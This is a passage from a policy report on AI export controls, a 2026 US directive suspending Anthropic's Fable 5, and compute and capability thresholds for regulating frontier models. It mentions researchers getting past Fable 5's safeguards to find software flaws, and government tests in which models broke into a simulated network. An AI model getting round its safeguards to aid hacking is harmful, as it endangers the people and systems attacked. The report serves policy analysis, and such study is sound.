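The October 2022 rule, which BIS revised a year later, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some equipment for making them. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip reached both of two thresholds. The first was for processing performance, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800, and Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 because it does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The second was for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because a training run is spread over thousands of them. This threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the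 A100's speed.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
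| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

Nvidia designed the H800 to compute as fast as the banned H100 but with slower links to other chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from its criteria and added a measure of performance per square millimetre, so that buyers could not get round the limit by combining many small, dense chips. A lower tier of the new rule began at a total processing performance of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score 2,368. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at inference because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data. The revised rule thus made training harder in China but left Chinese companies a capable chip for running models.

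In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. The controls then loosened much further. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a January 2026 rule ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS would now consider each sale individually, subject to a 25 per cent tariff, a 50 per cent cap on volume, outside testing and checks on the customer.

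The H200 scores more than three times the 2022 limit. The ceiling for case-by-case reviews was 21,000, and the MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials had set the number just above a product that a company wanted to sell, as they had with computers in 2000. In 2000, however, ordinary machines were catching up with the limit, whereas the H200 was still far better than anything Chinese companies made. The government was also giving up some of its control in return for a share of the proceeds. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, a respectable argument but one that is hard to reconcile with the original argument that China should not have the chips.

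### Rented and smuggled chips

Companies based in China needed a licence to buy these chips wherever in the world they planned to install them, as BIS (2026) repeated in guidance that May. But they could still rent time on leading chips they couldn't buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. For example, a Chinese customer could log in from Beijing to use chips owned by a Malaysian firm, and only data would cross a border.

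In November 2026, BIS issued a 132-page rule aimed at overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Chip exporters and data centres must now investigate who owns their customers, and exporters need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass them on. The rule applies to data centres supplying "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites CNN. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving those customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. Hindustan Times'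 *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, while the administration was divided over chip sales.

Large numbers of restricted chips have probably been smuggled into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Part of the evidence is public trade data, in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The ratio by itself proves little, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in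 China's figures. The ratio also includes unrestricted servers.

The prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and his colleagues argue that only AI servers are that expensive. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth at least about $11 billion for the year. The prices don't reveal which shipments lacked a licence, since BIS had begun considering H200 sales that January, and SemiAnalysis does not publish its private sources. But American investigators also suspect that chips are being diverted to China, and since 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments have been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips on a large scale, as part of their inquiry.

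### How far China lags

Chinese AI chips are years behind Nvidia's. In September 2025 Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, published its plans for the next three years. Its 2026 chips would do about a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia had begun shipping in 2022. Huawei expected to match the H100 at the end of 2027. It also had trouble making enough chips. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei partly makes up for slow chips by linking more of them together, much as buyers in the 1990s built clusters of small computers, but this takes more electricity.

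Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises tests that the British and American governments ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the break-in once in ten tries, and the strongest American models did so six or seven times. Given 41 recent flaws in a web browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from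 them. The gap on these tests is clear but not enormous, though cyberattack skill may not be typical of other abilities.

Several things could explain how Chinese developers stay so close with such poor chips. They have had access to H800s, rented chips and smuggled chips, and they have improved their training methods. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on another developer's model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that such adaptation, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the belief that chips are a permanent bottleneck.

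This does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The shortage may also limit the use of models more than their training. A developer with few chips can train one strong model but then lack the chips to serve many customers or run thousands of copies as research assistants. Introl thinks the controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China, which can be true even if the gap between their best models is narrowing.

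### What the controls cost sellers

In the financial year before the H20 ban, Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion, 13 per cent of its total. By comparison, licence applications for China under the old computer controls came to only about $35 million in 2004. When the US government restricted the H20, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, but its total revenue still rose by more than half that year. Buyers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than the industry could make, so Nvidia could sell them much of what China would have bought. If the shortage ends, the same controls will cost Nvidia more because it will have fewer other buyers for those chips.

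The November 2026 rule immediately affected other companies. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and his colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia they could not ship servers already ordered, and that banks paused loans for related projects.

Nvidia's larger fear is that the controls give its competitors a protected market. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that they may have given Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, the protected market that subsidies never could. The $70 billion is the business that Chinese chipmakers might win, not an estimate of what American firms have lost. American rules are not the only cause of this opening, since Chinese officials discouraged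 companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 even when Washington allowed it.

### The rule on model weights

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to models. BIS created a new entry on the control list for the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Woodward and Rogoyski give the threshold as 10^26 operations of training compute. The law firm King & Spalding describes a worldwide licence requirement with exceptions for 18 allies and partners. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, because there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download a model that is as good.

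The rule applied to copying a model's weights abroad. A customer in Brazil could still have used an American model over the internet, because the weights would have stayed on the company's servers. Developers would therefore have lost few ordinary sales, though the rule would have limited where they could install their best models. The rule also capped chip exports to most of the world, which Nvidia and several allied governments opposed. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation.

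### The June 2026 directive

A year later the same administration went further than the rule it had scrapped. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations to use in defending their software (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Three days later the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

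Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

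The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It later found that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack in the report. If that is right, the order withheld almost nothing that foreigners couldn't get elsewhere, and it would have failed the test of foreign availability that usually governs dual-use controls. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, although it also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre judged the safeguards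 extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The standoff had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

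The legal basis was doubtful. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. One provision in the letter concerns military intelligence services in a few countries such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to civilians from countries such as Canada. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later. However, the November rule on rented chips also treats remote access as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, to give BIS explicit power to control remote access, which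 suggests that many legislators thought BIS didn't already have that power.

### How allies responded

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but Newsday (2026) reports that he called its reaction "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if the supply might stop at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted countries or companies access to the restricted models. The European Commission said that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

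Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that companies responded to the ban by rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from outside the United States, and that the heads of Nvidia and Adobe were among those pressing the administration to restore access. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an open letter in which more than 100 senior American and allied security experts also asked for access to be restored. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban helped make Chinese open-weight models attractive, because no government can suddenly switch them off.

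Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis was enough to make Europe, a close ally, build its own system at great expense. A European frontier model would be harder to build, and 18 days may be too short to change anyone's plans permanently. But allies complained about losing the best models even though the older ones were still on sale, which is some evidence against the idea that customers would hardly notice a limit at the frontier.

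### What the controls left alone

None of these measures limited what an American company could train. The chip controls may have helped American developers, who could buy chips that would otherwise have gone to China. Under the rule on weights, a company could have built a model of any size as long as it kept the weights secure. Even the June order did not forbid Anthropic to work on its next model, though for two weeks it barred the company's foreign researchers from using the current one.

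The chip controls have lasted four years, with many changes, while the June order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The order ended sooner partly because it was improvised and responded to a problem that Anthropic could fix, and partly because it hurt different people. The chip controls fell mainly on Chinese developers, who have no say in Washington, and on sellers who had plenty of other customers. The order also took a product away from American businesses and allied governments, and many of them demanded it back within days.

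Graylin and Rosenwasser think that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading to other countries. They think Washington would do better to improve regulation at home, which they believe it could do without stifling competition. However, regulation that kept the strongest models off the domestic market would put American customers in the position they were in that June, and for much longer.

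## Drawing the line by training compute

Nearly every law and proposal on frontier AI draws its line by training compute. Regulators use it because it is one of the few things they can know about a model before training starts, though hardly anyone thinks a large number of operations is dangerous in itself.

### Why regulators count operations

A developer can work out the compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. Size means the number of parameters, another word for weights. Data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As each token passes through the network, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. That makes six per parameter per token:

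training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Leading models train on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that many tokens would take 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

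Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for controlling compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of power, which outsiders can detect. Governments can keep the chips from people they don't trust. Compute is also a number, so a rule about it leaves little room for argument. But regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on the figures companies give them, and Ansari finds that none can check those figures independently.

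Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities find only the ones testers thought to look for.

### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. An earlier California bill, which the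 governor vetoed, had a cost threshold as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts it at $100 million.

None of these thresholds stops anyone from training a model, but the limits in draft treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four gave numbers for these limits. The four are by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre (*Keep The Future Human*), and Andrea Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*).

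| Law or proposal | Extra duties, licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | None |
| California law | 10^26 | None |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not given | 10^25 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |

The 100-billion-parameter model would fall just below the European threshold and well below the American ones. It would be legal under three of the treaty drafts and nine times over the limit in the fourth. The limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, largely because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, so they leave a wide margin.

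Belfield sees 10^26 operations of training compute as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and expects the threshold to rise so that it always covers only a few frontier systems. He points out that only a few companies can afford such training runs, and that they do them only once or twice a year.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The strictest and most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft's fifteen articles would bar every member country from building superintelligence or letting anyone build it on its territory. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto, and a technical body would set the detailed rules.

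New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to let inspectors see the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. The technical body could make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

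To stop people from training in secret, the agreement would also control chips. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to inspectors. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold to match the limits on training. Working at a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check what the monitored chips were doing. If inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

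Governments would also ban or closely supervise research that made general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on training models across scattered sites and designing better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

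People could keep using existing AI models under the plan. Scher and colleagues allow this because they judged in August 2025 that the models of the time were not capable enough to do much to advance AI research themselves. If a model could, they say, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be much more intrusive. Whether people could keep using existing models, which is the plan's most attractive feature, therefore depends on when countries sign it.

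### How narrow a limit is it?

Someone who uses a chatbot at work would notice no change at first, but the ceiling is far below the frontier. The largest training runs in 2025 probably used a hundred times as much compute, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, used more than ten times as much. MIRI counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, while Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. The models above 10^24 included DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download.

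A training run at the ceiling, two years on 16 H100s, would use about 280,000 chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost less than a million dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading system. The ban would therefore begin at training runs that a small company could pay for. The chip rules would reach even further, since MIRI describes 16 H100s as roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead.

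The draft is narrow in that it leaves most present uses of AI alone, but it would stop nearly everything that makes general-purpose models better. It goes much further than a limit on a handful of giant training runs because Scher and colleagues don't think such a limit would remain effective on its own.

### How fast the threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute by improving the network's design, the training procedure and the data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. The most widely used estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 but would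 have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach it falls threefold each year, developers will be able to reach it with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth as much, after about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3).

The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates a factor of several a year, possibly ten or more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 when it holds data and model size fixed.

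| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^26 ability to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

A treaty could live with the top row. With the bottom row, it would be out of date before most countries had ratified it.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues looked only at the main stage of training, while MIRI's figure includes the later refinements that teach a model to reason through problems. Those refinements have added a great deal of ability for comparatively little training compute. But reasoning models also do more computation each time someone uses them, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from shifting computation to inference.

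MIRI also draws its trend line only through the models that used the least compute at each date. The line therefore measures how little compute a follower needs to match what a leader has already done. Followers can learn from a leader's published methods and from its model's answers, and some tune their models to the tests. Catching up is still what matters for a threshold, because a developer who wants to stay below it only has to repeat an old result. If a worldwide ceiling stopped the leaders, followers would in time have less to copy, and the rate would probably fall.

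The data are also sparse. One check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a trend wherever three successive models each used less compute than any before. Epoch AI thinks relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suspects most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Three- to fourfold is still a common estimate, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources for it, one of them a guess by Amodei.

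Many improvements in training methods may help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that two changes may account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. Both save more in larger training runs, and compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so the gains that researchers measured over time may really have come from increasing scale. If this is right, a limit on training compute would weaken more slowly, because developers confined to small runs would gain much less from new methods. This is the best reason to hope that a compute limit could last, though it rests partly on extrapolation from small experiments.

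An average rate also hides jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual pace. Regulators would expect a steady threefold decline each year, but they might learn of another advance as large as the transformer only after someone had used it.

### Ways around the threshold

A developer can also stay under a threshold by using existing techniques. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, giving it extra training on a particular kind of task. It can reuse parts of other models, or enlarge a small model that someone has already trained. It can also use more compute at inference, letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

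Lawmakers can deal with some of this by counting later training as well as the original run. California's rule adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the original total, and the MIRI draft has its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of old models. But that limit is hard to enforce in small clusters. The draft doesn't require inspection of a cluster of 16 H100s, which would reach the limit in about ten weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

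Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers, is harder to count because the student's total includes only its own training run, even if the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then a small company's model might legally count as a frontier model because it was trained on a few thousand answers from a chatbot. If the company got those answers from another country through a false account, the regulator would probably never know.

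Using more compute at inference can make a model more capable without further training. Ansari gives the illustration of an ability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers at once but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. The laws he reviewed don't cover inference compute. Caputo doubts that the AI Act's wording, which refers to the compute used for a model's training, can be read to include it.

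However, someone who trains a small model once and keeps it on a laptop must still pay for long reasoning every time they use it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that if dangerous ability needs a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those under a regime like MIRI's. This constraint helps most against dangers that need sustained work, such as automated AI research, and much less against someone who needs a single good answer.

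### Moving the line

Suppose a government decides in 2025 that whatever a training run of 10^26 FLOP can produce is too dangerous to allow. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers will be able to produce the same thing with about 10^25 FLOP by 2027 and 10^24 by 2029. A fixed threshold would still stop the biggest runs but would miss these smaller ones. Lowering the threshold to keep up would extend the ban from a few frontier companies to dozens of ordinary developers, and eventually to universities.

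Many writers on compute thresholds want them raised. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26, and Belfield expects increases too. They use "frontier" to mean the leading models at any given time. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold has to rise at that rate to keep covering only the leaders. A threshold that tracks a fixed level of danger has to fall by a factor of three or more each year. At those rates, two thresholds that start at the same number will be 225 times apart in two years. The proposal to restrict only the most dangerous frontier of AI assumes that a single threshold can both cover only the leaders and track a fixed level of danger.

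Lowering the threshold also makes violations harder to find. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about four months. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can find it reliably by its cooling plant. Doing 10^24 operations in the same time would take only 100 chips, which fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary commercial air conditioning. Even 1,000 chips need no more cooling equipment than a hospital or supermarket might have.

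Governments may not need to keep lowering the compute threshold as dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. If an ability reaches cheap models four years after it reaches the frontier, hospitals and power companies have four years to prepare. This is a fair argument for a pace limit or a licence, under which defenders would have better models by then, but not for a fixed ceiling, under which they wouldn't. Scher and colleagues also doubt that preparation is always possible, since in some fields, perhaps including biological weapons, attack may stay much cheaper than defence.

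Al Ramiah and colleagues explain how officials could revise the compute threshold. An expert panel would meet regularly and run a broad set of tests on new models. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier one, the panel would lower the threshold to match. The AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law, though the Act gives no formula for this. The MIRI draft would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days.

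This would work better than a number fixed in law, but the panel would learn that 10^25 FLOP is enough for some ability only after somebody had trained a model with that ability. If the developer has already published the weights, lowering the threshold will not get them back. A safety margin would help. MIRI's ceiling provides one by sitting about a hundred times below the largest runs of 2025. By the table above, that margin would last between one and ten years.

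### Restricting research

The other way to protect a threshold is to slow the research that erodes it. A limit on compute might do this by itself, because researchers need compute for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. For each innovation, it estimated how many operations the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

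The 36 innovations often took very little compute to develop. Nine took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips that are now very old. That is 250 times less than the level at which the MIRI draft would require permission. If researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

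He may underestimate their effect. He counts only published experiments, which leaves out the failures, and he often omits the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a large model. Closed companies may also do research that uses more compute. Compute requirements are growing too. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical one will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which is MIRI's ceiling. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for ideas that work at small scale, which are the ideas that weaken a threshold most.

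Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research directly. They say this is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because AI improves through both compute and methods, and limiting one would still let the other advance. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and employment records.

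This restriction does not seem narrow. A chip can be kept in a locked building, but a better training method may be a page of mathematics that a researcher comes across while working on something harmless. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods is cleverer, since inspectors could refuse a run that used an unfamiliar technique even if nobody knew who had invented it. But the list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, and below that the agreement would depend on finding out what researchers were thinking about.

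### Whether the option will last

Barnett's later paper, *The Closing Window*, asks how long governments will be able to impose such a regime. He lists fifteen developments that could make it unworkable and sorts them by whether governments could reverse them. He considers companies' political influence and states' refusal to allow inspections reversible. Chips that have spread into many hands would be difficult to recover. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot be made to forget a method.

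He worries most about the training of a model that is itself dangerous or can automate AI research. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on just a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and no developer can prove that it has deleted every copy. Once such a model exists, a government would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, rather than just a small number of large data centres. And if the model can do research, rules that apply to human researchers become much less effective.

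Barnett doesn't claim to know when it will be too late. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, following AI capabilities, and talking to China. Barnett works for MIRI and wants to keep the option open, and his paper lists ways to lose it without estimating how likely each is. But most of his recommendations are a small burden compared with a ban, and they would also be useful to a government that only wanted to slow development or enforce a licensing rule.

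How accurate a compute threshold must be depends on what happens to the models above it. If they are banned, every error either forbids something harmless or permits something dangerous. If they are only tested, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and pays a fee. Ansari accepts compute thresholds as a first filter of this kind. Such a filter can also be set well below the frontier without stopping anyone's business, which compensates for several years of algorithmic progress reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. It would still miss a small model trained on a large model's outputs, unless regulators also chose some models for testing based on their capabilities.

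## Drawing the line by dangerous capability

A capability threshold is a rule that applies once a model shows a certain ability in tests, however much compute went into training it. Because it depends on the dangerous ability itself rather than on compute, which is only a proxy, it covers small but dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. It also seems better for developers, because they could keep improving their models at everything except a few listed abilities. That advantage holds only if they can leave those abilities out, or block access to them, without making the models worse at what customers pay for.

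### Four steps and their weak points

Regulators would have to name a capability, test models for it, decide how much of it is too much, and attach a consequence.

Any list of capabilities will have gaps. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, warn that the uses of large general models are hard to foresee, so testing has to continue after release. The capabilities on the list are also hard to define. "Able to assist hackers" describes any competent programming model, but a definition tied to one kind of attack would miss new ones.

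Testing a finished model happens after training, when someone could already steal the model and its developer may already be using it. Testing partly trained versions gives earlier warning, but only of abilities that have begun to appear. Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. The most informative test for biological weapons would be to see whether amateurs could make one with the model's help. Nobody should try that, so testers rely on exam questions and harmless laboratory work. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder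 to measure.

Most abilities grow gradually, so any threshold is partly arbitrary, and experts can disagree for months about whether a model near it has crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter biological safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although its tests had not shown that it did. This sort of caution imposes little burden when it leads to a better filter, but it would impose a very large one if it led to a ban.

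The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that preliminary evidence suggested Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. In August 2026, OpenAI therefore confined work on Astra to more secure research systems. Over the next week, Astra-class models' share of the chips used in the training work that the company analysed fell by 59 per cent. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction worked if the aim was to contain one dangerous model, but it did almost nothing to slow the company down.

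### Biological weapons

Help with biological weapons is the easiest of the main dangers to separate from ordinary work, because hardly any customers want it. Developers have two main ways to block it. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, usually adding a second program that screens questions and answers. Or they can remove the dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual pictures for its image generator DALL-E 2.

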